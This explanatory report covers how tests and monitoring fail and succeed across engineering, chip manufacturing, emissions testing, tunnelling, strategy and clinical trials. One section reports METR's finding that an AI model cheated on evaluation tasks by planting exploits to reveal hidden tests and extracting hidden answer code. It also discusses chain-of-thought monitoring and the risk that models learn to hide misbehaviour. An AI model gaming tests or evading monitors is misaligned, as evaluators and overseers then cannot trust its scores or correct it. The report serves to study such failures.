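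These records take storage and processing time, so operators often trace only a sample of requests. If a service handles a million requests a day and traces 1% of them at random, a fault that hits one request in 10,000 affects about 100 requests a day, and there is a 37% chance that none of those are traced. Operators can instead decide whether to keep each trace after the request finishes, which lets them keep all the slow and failed ones. Either way, the traces omit any event that no programmer arranged to record, as with the instrument resets that F-35 pilots had to write down by hand.

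### Ariane 5: a part reused outside its limits

Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after its main engine started. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, including its software, was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

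One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The programmers had found seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin kept the values small enough. For the horizontal velocity number, that was true on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number grew too large and the computer shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup, which had the same software, had failed the same way about 0.05 seconds earlier. The routine served no purpose after lift-off, but the designers had kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

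An interface check comparing the largest horizontal velocity the unit could handle with the velocity in Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have caught this. Nobody could make that comparison from the unit's specification, because it did not state the software's limits and the project partners had agreed to leave out the Ariane 5 trajectory. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board said that declaring such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

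The board concluded that engineers could also have exposed the failure by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight. Instead, the simulations of complete flights used a software stand-in for the unit, which did not reproduce the failure. The engineers had planned to include the real unit but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered it already fully qualified and partly because their test signals could not match its precision. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought it clearly better to give up some accuracy and test the real unit with the rest of the system.

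A second interface failed. After shutting down, the unit sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data and used to steer. A check to distinguish diagnostic data from flight data would have been sensible, but the board judged that the mission's loss was inevitable once both units had been lost.

Ariane's telemetry, the data it radioed to the ground, was also incomplete. It could include failure details from only the first inertial unit to fail. Investigators had to get the other unit's details from its memory, recovered from wreckage scattered over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. The board recommended sending more data whenever any component fails.

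### Mars Climate Orbiter: mismatched units

The written specification was correct for Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost on 23 September 1999. It required a file on the spacecraft's thruster firings to give their impulse (force multiplied by time) in newton-seconds. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the ground software wrote it in pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a firing of 10 newton-seconds appeared in the file as about 2.25, which the navigators' software treated as 2.25 newton-seconds.

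A range check would probably have missed this, because 2.25 and 10 are both believable values. An end-to-end test would have caught it. Engineers could have run the ground software on a firing whose impulse they had calculated independently, passed the file to the navigation software, and compared the result with their own figure. NASA found no sign that anyone had run such a test.

The spacecraft's own software, which used the right units, also calculated the velocity change from each firing and sent the result to Earth. The navigators did not learn that these figures existed until long after launch. NASA's investigators thought that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error.

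The tracking data alone revealed little. Navigators measured the spacecraft's velocity from the shift in its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrust was mostly at right angles to that line. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft's single solar panel, so small errors accumulated over the nine-month journey.

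Within about a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, the navigators could see that the data understated the effect of the firings, but the team tried to resolve the discrepancy by email instead of through the formal system for reporting anomalies. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and in its *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, JPL director Edward Stone stressed the failure to recognize and correct a simple error.

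The last planned course correction, on 15 September, was meant to bring the orbiter within 226 kilometres of Mars on its first pass. Over the following week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it fell to as low as 110. The spacecraft could not survive below 80 kilometres, and NASA later reconstructed the actual figure as 57. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path but did not carry it out. It had neither prepared one nor set criteria in advance for when to use it.

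## What a passed test does and does not show

The inertial unit whose failure ended the first Ariane 5 flight had passed its qualification tests for Ariane 4. A pass means that the tester found no fault under the conditions of the test. To judge how likely it is that the item works, a buyer also needs facts that the result does not include, such as how many of the items tested were faulty.

### From fault coverage to faulty parts

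Chip makers call the share of faulty chips among those that pass the *defect level*. In 1981 Williams and Brown published a formula for it. Let Y be the *yield*, the share of manufactured chips with no faults, and let T be the fault coverage of the test:

defect level = 1 − Y^(1−T)

To derive it, suppose that a chip can have n faults, each occurring independently with probability p. The probability that a chip has none of them is (1 − p)^n, which is the yield Y. A chip passes if it has none of the nT faults that the test can detect, which has probability (1 − p)^(nT), or Y^T. All good chips pass, so the good share of the passing chips is Y divided by Y^T, or Y^(1−T), and the faulty share is 1 − Y^(1−T).

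The formula gives these numbers of faulty chips per million shipped:

| Fault coverage | Yield 50% | Yield 80% | Yield 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 34,100 | 11,100 | 2,560 |
| 99% | 6,910 | 2,230 | 513 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 51 |

A test with 99% coverage leaves 13 times as many faulty chips when the yield is 50% as when it is 95%, so a contract that specifies only coverage does not specify the quality of the chips the buyer receives. At a yield of 80%, limiting faulty chips to 100 per million requires 99.955% coverage.

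Real factories do not follow the formula closely. In *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect*, a review of such models, de Sousa (2000) explains that faults are neither equally likely nor independent. They tend to cluster, so a faulty chip often has several, and the test needs to detect only one to reject the chip. If a test detects 90% of faults, a chip with one fault escapes one time in 10, but a chip with three escapes about one time in 1,000.

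De Sousa's own formula allows for clustering of faults. With strong clustering, it gives about 850 faulty chips per million at 80% yield and 99% coverage, instead of 2,230. De Sousa claims a larger benefit, that a test can leave ten times the share of faults uncovered, but that comparison holds the average number of faults per chip fixed and lets the yield change. At the same yield, the share is about 2.6 times as large.

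The test circuit can also be faulty. In *Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage*, Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara (2005) re-examined the formula for chips with built-in self-test, where the same factory process makes the tester and the circuit under test. If the self-test always reports a pass in one chip per 1,000, then at 80% yield and 99.9% coverage, the number of faulty chips per million that pass rises from 223 to about 470.

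The formula's largest omission is faults missing from the fault model. At 100% coverage it predicts no faulty chips, regardless of which faults the model leaves out. De Sousa remarks that engineers who demanded 100% coverage of stuck lines at any cost would have felt completely safe once they had it, although other faults could still escape detection.

### Processors that pass and then compute wrongly

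Operators of large data centres have found such escapes in processors. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes processor cores at Google that occasionally miscalculated although the processors had passed their manufacturing tests. Often the wrong result was the only symptom, a failure engineers call *silent data corruption*. At Meta, one machine sometimes computed a file's size as zero, and a database lost files as a result.

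In 2021 Google and Meta gave only rough figures, with Google reporting a few bad cores per several thousand machines and Meta reporting hundreds of bad processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million processors at Alibaba over 32 months with 633 test programs from the manufacturer. They found that 3.61 in 10,000 were faulty. For every 10,000 processors, 0.78 failed on arrival, 0.18 after delivery to the data centre, 2.31 when staff reinstalled the system software before putting the machine to work, and 0.35 during regular testing in service. Most of the faulty processors had passed at least two rounds with the same test programs, though the rounds may have differed in length.

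Google's later figures are worse. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 chips per million escape the manufacturers' tests, including those that develop a defect early in service, against an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million silently compute wrong results. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 across platforms, and newer generations were not clearly better.

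Alibaba and Google found faulty processors at different stages. Tests before service caught 90% of the faulty processors Alibaba identified. On one of Google's platforms, tests in the last few days before use caught 12%, while crashes and other suspicious events in service revealed 49%. Part of the difference is probably due to counting, because Alibaba's total includes only processors that failed its test programs and so leaves out any whose faults those programs could not expose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some faults escaped the programs and still affected services.

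### Why the factory tests miss them

Factory tests run under limited conditions, and some defects appear only outside them. One Alibaba processor failed a test only above 59°C, which is within its normal operating range. Days of testing at lower temperatures found nothing. Another processor failed one test only if a different test had run first and heated the chip. On a third, errors became rarer after an update made the test software more efficient, because it then produced less heat.

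A passed test also shows less when the test is short. Mitra and colleagues ran many tests on processors known to corrupt data and counted a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 51 days per processor. They report that manufacturers often consider it impractical to test a chip for more than several minutes. At the median rate, a ten-minute test would catch such a chip about one time in 7,300. Meta (2022) describes testing for a few hours at the vendor and, at best, a couple of days at the company that assembles the servers. Even a two-day test would catch such a chip only about 4% of the time.

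The right test can find a fault much faster than that. At Alibaba, the error appeared more than once a minute in about half of the pairings of a faulty processor with a test it failed. But it is hard to know which test to run, and the usual fault models offer limited help. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one class of defects, more than 90% of the detections in scan testing happen by luck, not because of the values that the fault model called for. Coverage figures can still be useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure the chance of catching a real defect.

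Some chips are also sound when the factory tests them and become defective later. Google returns fewer than 10% of its defective chips to the manufacturers, choosing those that seem most worth studying. Of the returned chips, 29% failed tests that they had passed before, which suggests that they had deteriorated since. The manufacturers could not reproduce the problem in another 36%.

For graphics processors, age seems to matter even more. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the clusters that ByteDance uses to train language models. Tests before deployment had caught a quarter of them, and about 40% showed their first error around a year after deployment. The sample is small and comes from one company, but it shows that a passed test can stop being valid as a processor ages.

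### New ways to catch silent errors

Most recent countermeasures use real work as the test. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective graphics processors. When a training run goes wrong, their system gives two copies of the run the same input and compares short fingerprints of the results. It then repeats the suspicious step on a healthy group of machines and on the suspect group to find the first calculation that differs. This works only if the engineers first remove every source of randomness, so that results from healthy machines match to the last bit. The system has handled 40 incidents and cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour. However, it starts only after someone notices an anomaly, so an error that makes the trained model slightly worse could go undetected.

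*ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that defects missed by factory tests can be inconsistent. The same instruction with the same inputs can give a right answer at one moment and a wrong one at the next, depending on what else the processor has been doing. The tool rewrites a program so that it executes instructions twice and compares the results. Testers no longer need to know the program's correct output, so they can use many more programs as tests.

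The tool exposed 100 defective servers among more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspect or known to be defective. Its checks caught 39% more than the checks already built into the same programs, and 69% more than *SiliFuzz* (2021), a system that generates short processor tests automatically. Running a faulty instruction by itself made only one of the analysed defective servers fail. The method cannot detect a defect that gives the same wrong answer both times.

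Scan chains are also useful in service. Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have built versions of a scheme that stores compressed scan patterns in flash memory beside the chip and runs them in the data centre. Mitra and colleagues report that it takes up about 1% of the chip's area, uses about 1% of its power and reduces its performance by about 3% while it runs alongside other work. When engineers learn of a new kind of fault, the operator can replace the patterns to test for it in chips that have already left the factory.

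Google also uses ordinary crash records to look for faulty cores. A software bug can crash any core, so Google suspects the hardware if at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes happen on one core. It also requires at least five crashes, in at least three different parts of the code, within 30 days. More than 70% of the cores this rule flagged turned out to corrupt data, and fewer than 10% were false alarms.

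Neither tests on machines in service nor tests on machines out of service are enough alone. Data Center Knowledge reports that at Meta, short tests run alongside normal work would find 70% of the corruptions within 15 days, and only tests on machines taken out of service could find the rest.

### When the builder knows the test

The faults discussed so far are accidental, so chance determines whether a test covers them. With 99.9% coverage, a test misses a random fault from the list one time in 1,000. But a builder who knows the test and wants to hide a flaw can always put it in the part the test doesn't cover, and the Williams–Brown formula then doesn't apply.

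Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example. The official American emissions test put a car on rollers in a laboratory and ran it through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the full emission controls during a test and reduced them on the road, where nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

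The laboratory instruments were accurate and measured the right quantity, but software in the car could detect when it was being tested. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. In September 2015, the company admitted to using the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. The European Union has since added a road test with portable instruments.

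An unpredictable test worked because the cars misbehaved in most normal driving. If an item fails in a fraction q of the permitted conditions, the chance that n randomly chosen conditions all miss the problem is (1 − q)^n. For a flaw that appears in 5% of conditions, 59 random tests give a 95% chance of finding it. A tester who sees no failure in n random tests can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Claiming a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the claim covers only the range of conditions the tester drew from.

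Random tests are very unlikely to find a flaw that appears only under one very rare condition. Someone who adds a malicious circuit to a chip, during design or in a factory the buyer does not control, can create such a flaw by leaving the circuit inactive until a particular event. If the trigger is a single value of a 64-bit number, random testing would take centuries on average to hit it. Tests based on fault models are not designed to find added circuits either, even at 100% coverage, because fault models cover only the intended gates and wires.

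Buyers therefore look for the circuit itself. They can compare a chip's power draw or timing with that of trusted chips, photograph the layers of a few samples, or check the design files each time they change hands. But a small circuit may change the power draw by less than the normal variation between good chips.

### An AI model that exploits the test

AI developers face a version of this problem even without a dishonest builder. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. Its main measure, the *50% time horizon*, is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

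METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard test-running software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

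The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats these cases:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It also notes that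 the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The cheating was at least visible. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw *chain of thought*, the working text it produces before an answer. OpenAI had also not trained the model against that text, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR finds it reassuring that fairly open misbehaviour was detected, because this suggests that monitoring would also detect something worse. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to evade detection. An evaluator who sees only test results cannot tell whether a model has stopped misbehaving or learned to hide it, and METR says that telling the difference requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

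### Matching the remedy to the gap

| How a faulty item passes | What helps | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The test never triggers a fault on the list | More test patterns, or test points near the hard-to-reach parts | Faults missing from the list |
| The list omits the fault | A longer list, or real work used as a test | Faults that neither one triggers |
| The fault needs heat, load or age | Checks in service | Errors made before the check |
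| The item or its builder can recognise the test | Hidden or randomly chosen tests | Flaws with very rare triggers |
| The builder decides what a checker can see | Test points chosen by someone else | Whatever that person also overlooks |

Longer fault lists take more time to test. Mitra and colleagues favour one method that may need 10 to 100 times as many scan patterns, which they consider affordable in a data centre, where test time costs less than in a factory. Much of the extra testing will find nothing. In one Alibaba environment with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never detected an error. Wang and colleagues suggest running all of them before a processor enters service, then giving more time to those that have found faults. This is efficient, but regular tests will then concentrate on the kinds of fault the operator already knows.

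A regulator can keep a test hidden without hiding the rules. It can publish the emissions limit and the range of speeds and temperatures where it applies, then choose the route on the day. A fixed set of hidden tests becomes less useful each time someone runs it, because builders learn what it contains. The tests and their answers must also be inaccessible to the item under test, which was not the case in at least one of METR's tasks.

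An outside checker is most useful if they also choose their own tests. Mitra and colleagues report that manufacturers and data centre operators sometimes use tests that are too similar, which makes it harder to estimate how many faulty chips both missed. Alibaba got its test programs from the company that made the processors. West Virginia University, by contrast, used different instruments under different conditions.

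Independence also depends on the terms of access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Before the work starts, a buyer or regulator who wants more than that has to secure the right to choose the test points and publish the results.

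## Test points in human plans: tunnelling, strategy and clinical trials

Engineers who dig in soft ground build checks into their plans because they have to start work before they know what the ground is like. Boreholes 10 centimetres wide on a 25-metre grid sample only about one part in 80,000 of the soil. If engineers design a wall for the worst soil that might lie between the boreholes, it is usually much stronger than it needs to be, but one designed for average soil sometimes fails.

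### The observational method

The *observational method* is a way round this problem. The engineer designs for the most likely conditions, decides what to measure during the work, and prepares changes in case the measurements turn out badly. According to the lecture notes *Observational method* (2019), Karl Terzaghi and Ralph Peck introduced it in 1948. Peck gave the first detailed account in *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969). His procedure has eight steps:

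1. Explore the ground enough to learn its general nature and properties.
2. Assess the most probable conditions and the worst conceivable departures from them.
3. Design for the most probable conditions.
4. Choose the quantities to measure during the work and calculate the values to expect.
5. Calculate the same quantities for the worst conditions that fit the available data.
6. Choose in advance a response to every significant departure that anyone can foresee.
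7. Take the measurements and work out the actual conditions.
8. Change the design to suit them.

Steps 4 and 5 show whether the chosen measurement can distinguish good ground from bad. If a wall is expected to move 30 millimetres in the likely soil and 80 in the worst, a reading of 75 suggests bad ground. If it is expected to move about 30 in both, the engineer needs to measure something else.

The method can save a lot of money. Suppose that a sixth level of supports costs £200,000 and that one site in five needs it. Keeping the steel ready at every site for £40,000, and spending the £200,000 only where the readings show it is needed, costs an average of £80,000 a site, compared with £200,000 for building it everywhere.

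Peck said the method fails where the design cannot change during the work, because engineers then cannot act on the readings. He also warned about progressive failure, in which one part gives way and overloads the next. Some structures hardly move before they break, so engineers cannot detect the danger in time.

Eurocode 7, the European standard for the design of foundations, tunnels and excavations, sets conditions for using the method. Before construction starts, the designers must set limits of acceptable behaviour and show that the ground will probably stay within them. They must plan monitoring with readings frequent enough to reveal a breach while a response can still succeed. The instruments and analysis must also be fast compared with how quickly the ground could change. The designers must have responses ready in case a limit is breached.

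These conditions determine how high a trip level can be:

highest workable trip level = limit − speed of movement × (time between readings + time to analyse them + time to act)

Suppose a wall may move at most 60 millimetres and is moving 2 millimetres a day. Surveyors read the instruments every two days, the analysis takes a day, and installing an extra support takes five. The trip level can be no higher than 60 − 2 × 8 = 44 millimetres. If the movement might speed up to 4 millimetres a day, the limit falls to 28 millimetres. Daily readings and same-day analysis would raise it to 36 at that faster rate, so faster monitoring lets the wall move further before anyone has to act. Many sites use two levels. At the lower one, engineers check the instruments and take readings more often, and at the higher one they act.

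O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, engineers at the consultancy Mott MacDonald, write that the profession has used the observational method safely for decades, provided that critical observations are timely, contingency measures are effective, and designers and builders communicate well. They still recommend Peck's eight steps as a checklist. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *What is the observational method?* notes that engineers often think of the method as a reaction to unforeseen events, although they can also plan for it from the start to avoid overdesign. The paper *2nd generation of Eurocode 7* explains that the revised code, due to replace the current one fully by 2028, keeps the method as a way of showing that a design is safe, and that engineers can combine it with statistical methods that update the probability of failure as readings come in.

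### Heathrow, 1994

In 1994 the British contractor Balfour Beatty was building an underground station at Heathrow Airport for a new rail link to London. It used the New Austrian Tunnelling Method, in which crews dig a short length, spray concrete on the exposed ground to form a lining, and measure how the tunnel moves. Crews use the measurements to decide how to support the tunnel, so the technique, like Peck's method, depends on observation. A trial tunnel in 1992 had gone well, but no one had yet built permanent tunnels this way in London Clay.

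Tunnels & Tunnelling's *Underground movement* describes the findings of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator. Readings near the access shaft showed that the central tunnel and the ground around it had been moving for months before the collapse. The tunnel's walls closed in faster after work began on the platform tunnels beside it, about a month before the collapse. In a sound tunnel of this kind, the movement should die away once the lining forms a closed ring, so the trend was a warning even if no single reading looked alarming.

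On the night of 20 October the lining cracked badly and the crews left. The tunnels collapsed in the early hours of the next day and kept failing for several days, and buildings above them slowly came down. No one was hurt. According to New Civil Engineer's *Heathrow Express collapse* (2012), the recovery took nearly two years and cost about £150 million, almost three times the value of the original contract.

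HSE concluded that people had failed to recognise warnings that were present from an early stage. For about three months no one properly checked substandard construction. Crews then damaged the tunnel by pumping grout into the ground, and repaired it badly about two months before the collapse. The final report blamed a mindset focused on "apparent economies and the need for production".

The contract made it harder for anyone to challenge the builder, Balfour Beatty. The client, the airport operator BAA, let the company certify the quality of its own work and only audited that scheme. Geoconsult, an Austrian firm, designed the sprayed-concrete tunnels, supervised them on site and regularly interpreted the instrument readings, but it was a subcontractor to Balfour Beatty, which would have lost time if the work had stopped. Nobody, including Geoconsult, objected when Balfour Beatty decided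 to drive both platform tunnels at once.

Muir Wood wrote *Coda* as a member of the board that oversaw HSE's investigation and as its expert witness. The chapter lists monitoring and a failure to investigate as separate factors. The distinction matters because engineers can only learn from a reading where to look. Investigators recovered a section of tunnel floor from another part of the project, and its central joint was too thick on one side and too thin on the other, with no steel running across it. If engineers had opened up the floor when the movement didn't stop, they might well have found defects of this kind.

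Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to safety offences in 1999. Wallis (1999) reports in *Heathrow failures highlight NATM (abuse?) misunderstandings* that a jury convicted Geoconsult after a 26-day trial. The fines totalled £1.7 million. The builders of a later Heathrow tunnel, which crossed the same rail line, reviewed the readings in daily meetings and published them hourly to the whole team. They had agreed emergency plans with BAA and the other parties beforehand, and a breach of a trigger value set off the actions in those plans.

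### Nicoll Highway, 2004

The builders of an underground line in Singapore had trip levels, which they called review levels, but repeatedly exceeded them without stopping work. They were digging a trench beside the Nicoll Highway, with concrete walls held apart by steel beams called *struts*. The struts pressed on horizontal beams called *walers*, which spread the force along the walls. The trench was due to reach 33 metres, the deepest excavation in marine clay in the country. It was about 30 metres deep when it collapsed on the afternoon of 20 April 2004, killing four people.

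According to the Singapore Government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005), the designers had used a soil model that overestimated the strength of the clay and had made the joints between the struts and the walers too weak. These errors and further deviations during construction left the support system about 50% weaker than it should have been. When the joints failed at the ninth level of struts, the rest of the system could not carry the extra load.

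Warnings had built up across the project for more than a year. Walls bent too far, the ground settled, walers buckled, and water and soil came through cracks in the walls. On the last day, the strutting made loud "thung" noises for six hours.

The engineers responded to the breaches with *back analysis*. In this method, an engineer adjusts the soil properties in the computer model until it reproduces the measured movement, then uses the model to predict the next stage. This is a legitimate part of the observational method, because step 7 of Peck's procedure requires some way of working out the actual conditions. It becomes dangerous when the result also replaces the breached limit.

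Suppose the model predicted 100 millimetres at the present depth and the wall has moved 150 millimetres. The engineer weakens the soil in the model until it gives 150, then runs it forward to the final depth, where it gives 220. If 220 becomes the new limit, the wall is within limits again although nobody has changed anything in the trench. But weaker soil also pushes harder on the struts, so the engineer should next check whether they can bear the load. The committee wrote that a back analysis made to justify continuing turns "from a benign tool to a treacherous contrivance". It found both of the critical back analyses geotechnically flawed, and all the experts agreed that, on the basis of the second, work should not have continued in that area.

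The instruments that measured how far the walls had bent were not scheduled for daily readings at key places during critical periods. The Committee of Inquiry's interim report, *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004), adds that a specialist's strut-load readings were wrong, although the main contractor and the project's owner, the Land Transport Authority (LTA), relied on them extensively.

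Correct load readings might not have been enough either, because engineers usually derive trip levels from the design. If a system has only half its calculated strength, a trip level at 70% of the calculated strength is 1.4 times what the system can carry, so the system would fail before the load triggered the alarm. Wall movement gave a warning at Nicoll Highway because the soil error affected the movement, whatever the strength of the joints. This is a strong reason to have someone else check the design that the trip levels come from, and to measure more than one quantity.

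No one ordered the work to stop. The committee called this a failing of the LTA's entire project team and held the LTA's most senior officer on the project primarily accountable. It also found that one person had been both the LTA's project director and the engineer legally responsible for supervising the works, and said the LTA should strongly discourage combining the two roles. It said senior managers had to be experienced enough to suspend the work when the data passed the predetermined levels.

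The LTA has since told site staff to report readings above trigger values immediately to a committee that includes senior staff. It also decided to appoint the instrumentation contractors itself and to hire independent engineers to check the designs of temporary works. Engineers have continued to use back analysis. On a later tunnel project in Singapore, they fitted their model to readings taken partway down, predicted the movements for the final stage, and concluded after a careful review that they could leave out a contingency strut. Because they made the prediction before digging that stage and kept monitoring to the bottom, the later readings could have shown it to be wrong.

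### Signposts for a strategy

A strategy depends on assumptions about rivals, budgets or the climate, and most of these are harder to measure than a tunnel wall. RAND, an American research organisation, developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army to address this problem. James Dewar and three colleagues described the method in 1993, after the end of the Cold War had removed the assumption behind much of the Army's planning. Dewar expanded it into a book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, in 2002.

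The planner first lists the assumptions in an existing plan. Dewar suggests searching the text for words such as "will" and "must", and asking why anyone would take each action, because unwritten assumptions tend to cause the worst surprises. An assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure would require significant changes to the plan. It is *vulnerable* if a plausible event could make it false while the plan is still running.

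For every assumption that is both, the planner defines a *signpost*, an event or threshold that clearly shows that the assumption has become more or less vulnerable. The planner also chooses *shaping actions*, which try to keep the assumption true, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. For example, a bus company might plan to close one of its two depots on the assumption that its fleet will not grow beyond 200 buses. "The city council votes to fund the northern route" is a better signpost than "demand picks up" because it leaves no room for argument and comes a year or more before the extra buses. As a shaping action, the company could offer the council more frequent services on existing routes instead. As a hedging action, it could lease out the closed depot for three years instead of selling it.

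London's flood defences show how much warning a signpost may need to give. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river, protects the city from storm surges but will become inadequate as the sea rises. In 2012 the Environment Agency adopted *Thames Estuary 2100*, a plan that works in a similar way to RAND's method but uses different terms. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. It has to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the barrier so that new defences are ready by 2070. A signpost that changed only once the barrier was inadequate would come about 30 years too late.

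A signpost can also change for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to track. In the winter of 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times, about as many times as its operators think is safe in a year. For 41 of those closures, heavy rain had swollen the river, and the operators were mostly keeping the tide out to make room for the floodwater. Someone who looked only at the total might have concluded that the sea was rising much faster than expected. The agency avoids this mistake simply by recording closures for river flooding separately from those for tidal surges.

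The evidence for assumption-based planning is weaker than the evidence for monitoring in tunnels. It consists mostly of worked examples and the judgement of planners who have used the method. A strategy can't be rerun under the same conditions, so when a signpost prompts a change of course, it is often impossible to tell what would have happened otherwise. The method's clearest benefit is that reviewers can challenge the list of assumptions before the plan begins.

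### Looking at a clinical trial before it ends

People understand test points best in clinical trials, because statisticians can calculate how often a given trip level will mislead. A trial compares patients who get a new treatment with patients who don't. At the end, researchers divide the difference between the groups by its typical random error. If the treatment does nothing, this ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers commonly treat 1.96 as the threshold for a real effect.

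If the treatment works or does harm, waiting for the end costs lives, so researchers also make *interim analyses* while the trial is running. Each look gives chance another opportunity. In 1969 Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated the effect of applying the 1.96 threshold at several equally spaced looks:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
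| 10 | 19.3% |

Five separate trials would give 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes the data from the earlier ones.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used correction in 1979. It sets a very high threshold at first and lowers it as the data accumulate. With five looks, the threshold at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k), which gives 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. This brings the chance of a false positive over the whole trial back to 5%. The last threshold is slightly stricter than 1.96, so the trial needs more patients to have the same chance of detecting a real effect, about 3% more for five looks and about 4% more for ten.

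Interim looks slightly raise the maximum number of patients a trial can need, but a trial of an effective treatment usually needs fewer. If a trial without interim looks would need 1,000 patients for a 90% chance of detecting the expected benefit, the same trial with five O'Brien–Fleming looks needs at most about 1,026. It stops after about 750 on average if the benefit is as large as expected, and nearly always runs to the end if there is no benefit. Stuart Pocock's older scheme uses the same threshold, 2.41, at every look. It stops trials of effective treatments sooner, but can need over 20% more patients than a trial without interim looks.

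The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol on 3,837 people who had survived a heart attack, used O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for seven planned looks:

| Look | Result | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 5.46 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| 6 | 2.82 | 2.23 |

With a fixed threshold of 1.96, the trial would have stopped at the second look because of a result that chance produces fairly often. Instead, it continued to the sixth look and stopped in October 1981, nine months early. By then 7.2% of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on a placebo.

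An independent *data monitoring committee*, usually a few doctors and a statistician with no stake in the result, sees the outcomes by group while the investigators and the sponsor do not. Doctors who knew that one group was doing better might steer patients towards it, and a company might want to stop as soon as its drug looked good. The committee agrees its rules before the first look, then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop, and the sponsor formally decides. The thresholds guide the committee but do not bind it, since it also has to weigh side effects, results from other trials and the quality of the data.

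Committees look for harm as well as benefit. In the 1980s doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs suppressed, then compared the drugs with a placebo. In April 1989 the trial stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after a review of the data. Of 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The heartbeat was a proxy, like the indicator light at Three Mile Island, and the two drugs improved it while increasing the risk of death.

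A trial that crosses its threshold early probably had some luck, so it tends to exaggerate the benefit. In the five-look example, if the true effect is as large as the researchers expected, a trial that stops at the second look must have overestimated it by at least 55%. At the third look, the minimum overestimate is only about 4%. This is another argument for thresholds that make very early stopping difficult.

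### When a test point changes the plan

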